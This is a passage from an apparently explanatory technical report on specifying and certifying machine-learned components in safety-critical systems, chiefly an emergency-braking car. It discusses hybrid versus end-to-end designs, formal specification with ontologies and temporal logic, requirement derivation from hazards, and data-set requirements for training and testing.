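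The chatbot's reliability depends on the translation. Suppose its early steps mistranslate 20 sentences in 1,000, and 15 of the mistranslations match no formula. Those 15 go to an employee, while the other five lead to the wrong action. The exact steps act as a filter, as Landgrebe says, but they stop only the mistranslations that match no formula.

An exact final step can still enforce a requirement, whatever the network does, if the requirement involves only quantities that the system obtains without the learned part. The braking car gets its speed from wheel sensors, so a rule can ensure that it never commands emergency braking above 60 km/h, provided the sensors and the code work. Such a rule cannot ensure that the car brakes for every pedestrian, because the car relies on the network to detect them.

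### The reviewers' objections and Rudin's alternative

The journal published the paper's anonymous reviews with Landgrebe's replies. One reviewer recommended acceptance and asked for more on law and ethics, which Landgrebe added. Another withdrew because they could not follow the mathematics. The third asked for major revisions, mainly because the paper did not do justice to other researchers who build prior knowledge into AI. Landgrebe added a section on alternatives such as Bayesian networks and logical constraints during training. In the second round, the same reviewer found him "slightly ungenerous" towards industry, which has its own standards and extensive testing. He then acknowledged that purely statistical systems can be certifiable in some manufacturing tasks, where the assembly-line process follows nearly exact laws.

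Landgrebe did not accept every criticism. When a reviewer pointed out that studies of animal vision had inspired some image networks, he added a note defending his view that networks and brains work in completely different ways. None of the reviewers questioned the claim about exact final steps, although the rest of the proposal depends on it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also rejects explanations added to a black box after the fact, but concludes that developers should instead train models simple enough for people to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that after-the-fact explanations cannot be fully faithful, because a fully faithful one would be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and even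 one that always agrees may rely on different features.

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful data. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. A learned model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to understand the results and correct the data improved performance much more.

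Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a major advantage on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, though she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. In the braking car, her approach suits the decision to brake, which depends on a few named quantities, better than it suits the detector. Landgrebe would leave the detector opaque and put exact steps after it. The two approaches are compatible, but neither makes the step from pixels to symbols readable.

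### What end-to-end driving has shown

Landgrebe wrote in 2022 that systems for real-world problems were rarely trained end to end, and he called it absurd to use such systems in mission-critical applications. Since then, several companies have built cars this way. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla replaced its modular driving code with an end-to-end network. Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, said the modular version was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, nobody has written a good rule for how a driver passing a cyclist on a narrow road should weigh the cyclist's comfort against the risk from oncoming traffic.

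Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the related reason that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. The symbol Person(17) leaves out which way the pedestrian's head is turned, which may be the best clue to whether they are about to step into the road. If the interface between two modules drops that information, no later rule can recover it. Landgrebe concedes that fully learned models are much more flexible than hybrids and that the choice depends on the requirements.

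"End-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so an end-to-end system can still have separate modules, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out. Developers can use errors in the final driving decision to adjust the weights of every module. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design. One module combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, and a vision-language model interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third module uses both results to plan the car's path. The modules exchange learned vectors, which carry information that nobody had to specify in advance. The system also outputs explicit objects and road features, which engineers can compare with what was on the road.

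By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) supports parts of both positions. The company found a large collection of small modules impossible to maintain, so it moved to fewer, larger models. But it rejects a single network that goes from pixels to steering, because people cannot easily see how such a network decides. A separate onboard layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This resembles Landgrebe's exact final step, except that the checking layer is itself based on AI. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and its head of onboard software warns about the risks of competitors' single end-to-end systems in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

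In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted type-approval to one of those competitors, Tesla's FSD Supervised. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. That summer, it reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents".

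So an authority can certify a largely learned driving system on the basis of tests, but this approval is for driver assistance only. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take the wheel at once, while sensors check that the driver is watching the road. Because a human was supervising the software during the 24 million kilometres, they do not show how often it would have failed alone.

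NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that independent researchers called the safety statistics Tesla supplied misleading marketing. RDW replies that it checked the company's data and did not rely on them alone. In the US, two Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged and were involved in fatal crashes. Popa's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons, and outsiders cannot tell whether the software caused the stops. RDW says the American and European software versions are not comparable, but the hazard is similar to the one that needed level D in the braking car.

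Even this system has explicit rules around it. In November 2026, RDW approved a change that cuts how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). An assessor can trace such a cap to a requirement and test it without understanding the network. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

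### Why an exact checker is enough in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct.

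Nobody had to explain the AI model or read the 17 million lines. Lean sends every proof to its kernel, a small program designed to accept only valid steps. Kernels can have bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in such bugs in 2026, when AI became very good at finding them. Several other checkers, written independently in different programming languages, therefore examined the proof too. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

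Landgrebe's claim is true in this case: a learned system followed by an exact final step gives a reliable result. This works because the entire specification is formal. Mathlib, Lean's main library, already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement before anyone had a proof. The checker also examines the proof itself, whereas the braking rule relies on a network's report about the street. Rejecting a proof is harmless because the AI can try again, but a car that rejects its detector's output still has to act within the next second.

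Mathematicians can make mistakes when they translate a theorem into a formal statement. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could easily assume so.

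An expert can quickly spot the error about zero, but larger statements are harder to check. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Still, mathematicians translate each statement only once and can take years over it, while the braking car translates a new image many times a second.

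Engineers can benefit as formal proofs come to require less human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 years of human work. In 2026 AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If this carries over to control software, proving that the exact steps of a hybrid meet their formal requirements should take much less work. Easier proofs would not supply a formal definition of a pedestrian in pixels, so the learned step would make up a growing share of the certification work.

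### How to choose

The choice should depend mainly on which quantities the critical requirements involve. If conventional sensors measure all of them, as with a limit on speed, an exact final step can enforce the requirement, and leaving that to a network would be careless. If a requirement involves pedestrians, the exact step contributes much less, and most of the evidence has to come from testing the network under either design.

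Developers should then ask whether symbols they can name would carry everything the task needs from one step to the next. For emergency braking, an object's type, position and movement probably cover most of what matters. They do not cover enough for driving through a busy city, so Waymo passes learned vectors between its modules and also outputs explicit objects.

A chain is much more attractive if the system has a safe way to handle the cases it cannot match. The electricity company can pass them to employees. An industrial robot can often stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

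The required assurance level can determine which design to use. Aviation currently caps learned parts at level C, which rules out a single network for any function at level B or above. A carmaker can split a level D requirement among the parts of a chain, but would have to add a separate part to a single network to do the same.

The maker must also consider how much evidence it can collect and how often the product will change. Waymo and Tesla can draw on data from millions of kilometres, but a firm that sells a few hundred forklift trucks a year cannot. Engineers can change one rule in a chain and repeat the tests that depend on it. Retraining a network may change its answer to any image, which means that much of the earlier test evidence no longer applies.

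For the braking car, these considerations favour a chain that runs a learned detector, then a physics calculation, then a rule. But a single network might pick up cues that the chain discards, such as a turned head, so the maker should not decide on principle alone. It could run both designs on the same recorded encounters. If the single network missed far fewer people, its less readable rules would be a weak reason to reject it. The better design might then let the network request braking and keep explicit rules for limits that code can enforce, such as the maximum speed.

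## Writing the specification with an ontology of the domain

The braking car's chain consists of a learned detector, a physics calculation and a rule, and each part needs its own requirements. To check that the parts add up to a safe car, requirements engineers use a relation that Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to systems with learned parts:

D, S ⊨ R

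R is what people want from the world (the car does not hit pedestrians). S is what the machine must do (detect a person in time, then brake). D is what the engineers assume about the world (the tyres grip, the person is visible). The sign ⊨ means that R must be true whenever D and S are both true. A car can do everything in S and still hit someone if an assumption in D is false. If the car has a machine-learned component, many of these assumptions are hidden in the training data.

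### From a hazard to a number

For the missed pedestrian, the derivation runs through five steps:

1. Hazard: the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path.
2. Safety goal: the car shall not hit pedestrians at speeds up to 60 km/h.
3. System requirement: the system shall detect the pedestrian too late in at most one encounter in 10,000.
4. Requirement on the learned part: the detector shall find the pedestrian in a stated share of camera images.
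5. Operating conditions: the light, road surface, visibility and speeds for which all this holds.

The fourth step is the difficult one, because the safety goal concerns encounters and a detector works on images. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents the whole derivation for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. Its system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, which rules out both missing pedestrians and braking for things that are not people. The detector must be 93 per cent accurate within 80 metres and may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The developers took the 93 per cent from an example in a guidance document and then confirmed that it worked for SMIRK, so an assessor could fairly ask why the car's safety requires 93 per cent and not 98.

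Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calculates the number from the safety goal. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in two out of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera delivers 12 images while there is still time to react, and the software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the software fails when there are seven or more misses:

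P(failure) = Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k images out of 12. The result stays within the goal as long as p is at most 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin.

The same method works for the braking car. At 60 km/h on a dry road, the car needs 17.4 metres to stop and travels another 1.7 metres in the 100 milliseconds allowed for the brake command, so the system has to confirm the pedestrian while they are at least 19 metres away. At ten images a second, 12 images take 1.2 seconds, during which the car covers 20 metres, so the pedestrian has to be visible from 39 metres. With those 12 images, a detector that misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of images would fail to confirm about one pedestrian in 20,000, which is half the target rate.

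This holds only if the misses are independent, and they are not. If the network misses someone in a black coat in one image, it will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later. Suppose 999 pedestrians in 1,000 go undetected in 5 per cent of their images and the thousandth in 90 per cent. The average miss rate is about 5 per cent, half of what the requirement allows, but the system fails to confirm one pedestrian in 1,000, ten times the target. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and argues that the formula serves only to set the requirement, which engineers must then verify on real image sequences. The per-image figure is therefore a useful design goal for the developers, but the assessor should also ask for the figure per encounter.

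Another option is to limit the number of consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a system whose software loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses. By the laws of motion, five more lead to a crash. A requirement that forbids 14 misses in a row can be used without assuming that misses are independent of each other.

With invented limits for light and occlusion, the detector's requirements on a dry road might look like this:

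| Light on the road | Part of the body visible | Speed up to | Person visible from | Images missed, at most | Encounters missed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, over 1,000 lux | 50% or more | 60 km/h | 39 m | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dusk or street lamps, 10 to 1,000 lux | 80% or more | 60 km/h | 39 m | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dusk or street lamps, 10 to 1,000 lux | 50 to 80% | 30 km/h | 15 m | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
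| Any other case | any | none | none | no requirement | no requirement |

On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, the required distance rises from 39 to 49 metres at 60 km/h and from 15 to 18 metres at 30 km/h. A tester can measure every quantity in the table. The table also shows that a half-hidden person who comes into view 15 metres ahead at dusk is covered at 30 km/h but not at 60. A separate requirement has to limit false alarms, since Pai's calculation covers only cases where there is something to detect.

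SMIRK's requirements are less precise here. The detector must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their size", with no figure for each size. The specification avoids most of the difficulty by limiting operation to clear daylight and rural roads, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. These limits are reasonable for a demonstration but too narrow for most car buyers.

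Conditions inside the camera matter too. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a requirement about pedestrians to each row of a grid of camera faults, such as scratched lenses and low light. Removing impossible combinations leaves five grids with 252 rows in all. But a scratched lens can coincide with low light, and combining the five grids would give about 80 million rows. The proposal leaves open how to choose the rows that matter.

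### Finding assumptions by making the system fail

The first draft of a specification always leaves out some assumptions. Bennaceur and colleagues looked for missing ones in a simulator, using a system much like the braking car, with an off-the-shelf detector followed by a fixed braking rule. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The detector consistently failed to detect children clearly enough to trigger braking. In 50 per cent fog it missed every child, and it sometimes detected adults late.

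Each failure can be fixed by changing S, D or R. The children were within the intended conditions, so the machine had to change. After the team retrained the detector on 1,000 labelled images of children, collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100 per cent to zero in normal weather. Another fix, braking gently at 30 per cent confidence and fully above 85 per cent, reduced collisions with children to two in 25 runs without retraining. These simulated samples are far too small to support a rate of one in 10,000, but they were enough to reveal an assumption about size.

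Engineers can also deal with fog by changing D so that the specification excludes it. The relation D, S ⊨ R then holds again, but the person in the fog is no safer. Excluding a condition helps only if the car can recognise it and respond, for example by warning the driver that emergency braking is off.

### Classes, relations and axioms

Requirements like these use words such as "pedestrian", "visible" and "wet road", which two teams may understand differently. An ontology fixes the meaning of each word. Most engineers write one in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. OWL is based on description logic, a family of logics whose designers limited what they can express so that a reasoner is guaranteed to reach an answer.

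An ontology consists of individuals (object 17), classes (Pedestrian), relations between individuals (rides) and axioms, which are statements that must always be true. In the notation below, ⊑ means "is a kind of", ≡ means "is the same as", ⊓ means "and", ∃ means "at least one", and ⊥ is the class with no members.

| | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian ⊑ Person | Every pedestrian is a person |
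| 2 | Child ⊑ Pedestrian | Every child is a pedestrian |
| 3 | Cyclist ≡ Person ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle | A cyclist is a person who rides a bicycle |
| 4 | Pedestrian ⊓ Cyclist ⊑ ⊥ | Nobody is both a pedestrian and a cyclist |
| 5 | OccludedPerson ≡ Person ⊓ ∃hiddenBy.Object | An occluded person is a person whom some object hides |
| 6 | WetRoad ⊑ LowGripRoad | Every wet road is a low-grip road |

A reasoner mainly checks such a list for subsumption and consistency. One class subsumes another if every member of the second must belong to the first. Axioms 1 and 2 imply that every child is a person, so a braking rule written for persons also covers children. The axioms and facts are consistent if they can all be true together.

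To answer either question, a typical reasoner tries to construct an example, such as a child who rides a bicycle. The child is a pedestrian by axiom 2 and a person by axiom 1. A person who rides a bicycle is a cyclist by axiom 3, but axiom 4 forbids anyone from being both a pedestrian and a cyclist. There is no other way to construct the example, so the reasoner reports that a child on a bicycle cannot exist.

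The error is in axiom 2, which should read Child ⊑ Person. Its author probably meant to give children a class of their own, which they need. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) gives the example of a database that records pedestrians without distinguishing adults from children. A car relying on it might predict that a child will check for traffic as an adult would, when the child is about to run after a ball. A careful reader would spot the mistake in a list of six axioms, but a reasoner is much more reliable than a reader when the list has 2,000 axioms written by several teams.

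A reasoner cannot find a gap in the same way, because an omission is not a contradiction. *PCICF* (2025) mentions detection algorithms that ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. Suppose the car's detector is required to find pedestrians and cyclists. A skateboarder is a person, but the six axioms don't classify them as either, so no requirement covers them and the reasoner reports no problem. An engineer who thinks of the gap could add an axiom that every person on the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Skateboarders would then belong to one of the two classes, though the training images might still not include any.

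### Missing facts in an open world

Most databases treat a missing entry as false, so a flight that is not in the timetable is assumed not to exist. OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which anything that is neither stated nor derivable is unknown. If the detector does not report a person in the car's path, an OWL reasoner does not conclude that the path is clear.

This caution is right because the detector may have missed someone, but a car that drove on only when the path was provably clear would never move. The engineers therefore have to close the world and treat "no person reported" as "no person there". Whether this assumption is justified depends on the detector's miss rate, so the specification should state the assumption explicitly and give the evidence for it. In many systems, the assumption is instead hidden in the rule engine, which treats missing facts as false by default.

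OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. SMIRK's operating conditions permit at most one pedestrian. If an engineer wrote that limit in OWL and the detector reported pedestrians 17 and 18, the reasoner would infer that 17 and 18 are the same person. It would report a violation only if someone also stated that the two are different, which the detector may be unable to determine.

### Vocabularies for operating conditions

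Engineers can take the classes for roads and weather from ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published for automated driving systems. It sets out a hierarchy of terms and a format for defining operating conditions with them. The three main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard addresses automation levels 3 and 4, at which the car drives itself under limited conditions. The braking car only assists a driver, so it would be outside the standard's main scope, but its makers could still use the vocabulary. BSI, Britain's standards body, gives guidance on applying the standard in *PAS 1883* (2025), and DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025) covers trains.

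Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that such standards rely on natural language, which test software cannot process. They rewrote the ISO hierarchy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple that checks values as engineers enter them. For example, their template accepts only lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres. They chose a restrictive definition, which allows only the conditions listed, rather than a permissive one, which allows everything not explicitly excluded. The restrictive form is the better default for safety because it keeps the car out of conditions nobody thought of, such as volcanic ash.

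OpenODD addresses the same need. ASAM (2025), an association that develops standards for vehicle testing and simulation, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD provides a data model, rules for including or excluding conditions, and exchange formats from spreadsheets to YAML, a text format for structured data. Unlike ISO 34503, it explicitly covers driver assistance. It also distinguishes the conditions a system is designed for from its current conditions.

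A program can then compare the two. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates YAML descriptions into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. In its parking example, the space must be longer than 12 metres and on a curve. The system must not operate if the surface has a puddle or snow and the space is on the hard shoulder or partly in the lane. When the space is 13 metres long, on a curve and on a snow-covered hard shoulder, the solver correctly finds that the situation does not meet these conditions. The tool handled 1,000 variables and 5,000 situations, and its running time grew in proportion to the number of situations.

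The example also shows what such a check can miss. Because the exclusion joins its two halves with "and", a snow-covered space away from the shoulder counts as permitted. This may be intentional, but the solver could not detect it if it were a mistake. A missing measurement causes a worse problem. If the car does not report the surface, the solver can choose a dry one and return that the situation fits. It is safer to check whether any value of the missing measurement would put the car outside its conditions and, if so, to have the car treat itself as outside them.

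These vocabularies are mainly taxonomies, with few axioms for a reasoner to use. ASAM's OpenXOntology goes further and defines the shared concepts of its simulation standards in OWL. In *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) built an OWL ontology of urban traffic with six layers, from the road itself to digital messages. They combined it with rules and applied a reasoner to drone recordings of real traffic to find scenes containing factors that make traffic dangerous. This suits the analysis of recordings, where labelled tracks supply the symbols and the reasoner can run slowly, but a car on the road has no labelled tracks and must reason in real time.

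Engineers have to divide the operating conditions among the system's parts, whichever vocabulary they use. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines a learned part's operating conditions as a description of its own inputs. Rain matters for the car's detector because it blurs the image, and for the physics calculation because it lengthens the stopping distance. The entry "rain" therefore leads to two requirements with different tests.

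### Requirements about time

OWL describes what is true at one moment. It has no built-in way to say that braking must follow detection within 100 milliseconds. Temporal logic adds operators for this: G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some moment from now on", and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true. As *TR2MTL* (2024) explains, the basic version, linear temporal logic, is unsuitable for durations, so engineers use metric or signal temporal logic, which attach time limits to the operators. A first attempt for the braking car might be:

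G ( PersonInPath ∧ v ≤ 60 ∧ spare < 5 → F[0, 0.1] Braking )

Here v is the speed in km/h and "spare" is the distance in metres that would remain after stopping. At every moment, if a person is in the path and less than 5 metres would remain, full braking must begin within 0.1 seconds. But a car that touched the brakes for an instant and released them would satisfy this formula. To prevent that, the engineer replaces "Braking" with:

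Braking U ( v = 0 ∨ ¬PersonInPath )

Now the car has to keep braking until it stands still or the person has left the path. But if the detector misses the person in a single image, the software may set PersonInPath to false, and the car may release the brakes. The formula should require the path to have been clear for some time, perhaps a second. Writing the requirement in logic gave the engineers something exact to test against imagined cases, though it did not reveal these problems by itself.

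Traffic law can be written in the same way. German law requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this into a formula that compares the actual gap with a safe distance calculated from both vehicles' speeds and the reaction time. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) notes that rules mostly use the operator "always", because drivers must obey them at all times, while descriptions of a disturbance in a test scenario, such as another car cutting in, mostly use "eventually" and "until".

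The specification of a learned component also needs probabilities, since no detector finds every pedestrian. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic, to cover probabilistic requirements. An industrial partner used it for an aircraft perception system that combines conventional and learned sensors, where all but two of the requirements were probabilistic. For the braking car, one such requirement could be that the system confirms a visible pedestrian within 1.2 seconds with a probability of at least 0.9999.

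### Letting a language model write the formulas

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, so some tools generate the formulas from text. TR2MTL uses a language model to translate traffic rules from ordinary language into metric temporal logic. FRET and VeriODD use fixed translation rules, so the same input always gives the same formula, but they accept only restricted English or structured text.

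A fixed translator rejects a sentence it cannot parse, but a language model may turn it into a correct-looking formula with a different meaning. The first braking formula above, for example, would pass any grammar check. If a model made such a mistake in 2 per cent of 300 requirements, the specification would contain six wrong formulas, and engineers would check the car against them in every later proof and test.

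Several checks can catch part of this. A solver can determine whether the formulas contradict each other and whether a formula is true for trivial reasons, such as its condition never occurring. A program can also generate a few short sequences of events that satisfy the formula and a few that violate it, for an engineer to review. An engineer who cannot read the logic can still notice that a sequence in which the car brakes for only a tenth of a second should not satisfy the formula.

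The most sensible approach is probably to have the model rewrite free text as restricted English and have a fixed translator turn that into logic. The engineer then reviews an English sentence, and the translator always produces the same formula from it. The company still has to measure the model's error rate on its own requirements, because published error rates for traffic rules are a poor guide to those for brake controllers.

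### No axiom for pixels

These axioms and formulas, like the dictionary definitions of a pedestrian, never lead to a description in pixels. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that people use machine learning because they cannot write clear requirements.

Their own answer is to use people as the standard. If a change to an image does not affect human judgement, it should not affect the network's. They measure the size of a change on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 − VIF, where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established measure of how much of the picture's information survives. About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The images had undergone one of eight changes, including frost,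 blur and altered brightness. For each change, the researchers looked for the threshold t at which human accuracy fell noticeably, such as 0.84 for frost. The requirement is then:

accuracy on images changed by at most t ≥ accuracy on the original images

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came close. With added noise, ResNet50, a widely used network, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, less than the uncertainty of the measurement. Other networks lost up to 8 points when the contrast changed.

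This is a requirement that a machine can check, but it has limits. It is relative, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians in clear images passes if it also misses only half in frost. A specification therefore also needs an absolute figure. The thresholds depend on the kind of image. For frost, the value fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with a set of low-resolution pictures, so the carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and its own camera. Human performance may also be too low a standard at night, when drivers often overlook people and an emergency brake would be most useful.

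Requirements on image transformations are also limited, whatever the threshold, because the transformations only change the appearance of an existing picture. For example, adding frost to a picture of a standing adult does not produce a picture of a wheelchair user.

Other requirements describe pedestrians through concepts that people can name, such as having a head or standing on the ground. SMIRK does this in a simple way, with a rule engine that rejects detected pedestrians who appear to be flying. Such a rule is easy to state and trace to a requirement, but it can only discard detections, not recover missed ones, and it might discard a child on a parent's shoulders. Checking more detailed concepts, such as having a head, brings back the original problem because a learned component has to find the head.

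*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract, which assigns to each true state of the world a set of outputs that the perception system may produce, without describing images. If a person is 30 metres away, for instance, the contract might allow any reported distance from 28 to 32 metres. Engineers can then try to prove that the car stays safe for every output in the set, without analysing the network. They must also show that the network keeps to the contract in the stated environments. For a camera, that means comparing the network's outputs with known positions in a large number of images, so testing is still necessary, and the contract specifies what to measure.

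The braking car's working definition of a pedestrian is therefore still a labelling guide, which is a set of written instructions for the people who mark up the training and test images. It includes sample pictures of hard cases, such as a person half behind a hedge or a child in a pushchair. The guide can take its list of classes from the ontology and its limits for light and occlusion from the table of requirements.

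## Collecting data and checking them against the specification

The table of requirements and the labelling guide describe the pictures that the braking car's detector has to handle, and the carmaker now has to collect those pictures. Since the data are part of the specification, a gap in them has the same effect as a missing requirement. The data set therefore needs its own written requirements.

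*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) names four properties to aim for: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) turns them into requirements that a team must write down, justify and check. For the braking car, they might look like this:

| Property | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every picture comes from a camera at windscreen height, in a country where the car is on sale | Compare camera positions; look for local signs and barriers |
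| Completeness | The pictures include every kind of person, light and weather in the specification | Count the pictures for each combination |
| Balance | Each kind of person appears in at least 5 per cent of the training pictures | Count the pictures for each class and each condition |
| Accuracy | The label marks the edge of the body nearest the car's path | Have several people label the same sample, and an expert review it |

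Old data can be reused only if they are relevant to the new use. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes a planned data set for city driving, warns that algorithms trained on pictures from passenger cars may transfer poorly to vehicles with a different viewpoint. A forklift maker who buys the detector could have this problem. The paper also considers taking weather records from a public service, but these come from meteorological models and may not match what the vehicle experienced. If a record gives "dry" for a rainy street, the completeness count will be wrong.

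Training data must be balanced across more than the classes the network predicts. AMLAS cites a DeepMind model for acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. Including equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected that imbalance. To illustrate accuracy, AMLAS cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye scans. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when the labels came from adjudication among the specialists instead of a majority vote.

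### Realistic proportions

Balanced data help in training but can give a misleading test score. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. It is 90.7 per cent when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany.

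Whether the braking car passes could also depend on the mix of day and dusk encounters in the test. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 20,000 by day and one in 2,000 at dusk. If a tenth of real encounters happen at dusk, it misses 0.95 in 10,000 overall, which meets the target of one. In a test with equal numbers of day and dusk encounters, it would miss 2.75 in 10,000 and fail.

Engineers can correct for this by weighting each result by how often its conditions occur. Wiesbrock adds these frequencies to an ontology, using train operation as an example. The modeller enters how common each value is and uses functions to describe dependencies, such as higher temperatures in summer. Software then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases according to those probabilities. The result is only as accurate as the frequencies, which may be little better than guesses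 for cases such as wheelchair users at dusk.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) applies EASA's objectives to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. It checks the proportions first and the combinations second, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. But adding rare combinations also changes the proportions. It is simpler to keep two test sets, one with realistic proportions and one of hard cases, and report the results for each separately.

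### Keeping test data separate

Developers divide their data into three sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and measure the final version on the test set. *Implementing requirements using ML*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, distinguishes this kind of validation, which is tuning by the development team, from validation in the rest of engineering.

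For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to have no data point in common with the other two. That rule is too weak for video if read literally. Suppose the carmaker has 12 images of each encounter, shuffles all the images and puts a fifth of them in the test set. For any test image, the chance that the other 11 images of the same encounter are also in the test set is 0.2¹¹, or about one in 49 million. Practically every test image would therefore have a near-copy in the development data, and the network could score well by remembering a particular coat. The carmaker should instead keep all images from the same drive, and preferably from the same street, in a single set.

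Altered copies cause the same leak if developers rotate or darken pictures before dividing them. Using the test set repeatedly causes another leak. Each time the team changes the network in response to test results, the test set becomes a little more like a validation set. EASA warns that correcting the data or training settings after a failed test may require a new test set, so the carmaker should plan for several.

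AMLAS also requires verification data that developers never see. A developer who knows which picture caused a failure can retrain the network until it gets that picture right, but it may still fail on similar ones.

### Counting what the data cover

The ontology and the operating conditions supply a list of attributes against which engineers can count pictures. For the braking car, there might be eight with four values each:

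| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Person | adult, child, wheelchair user, person with a pushchair |
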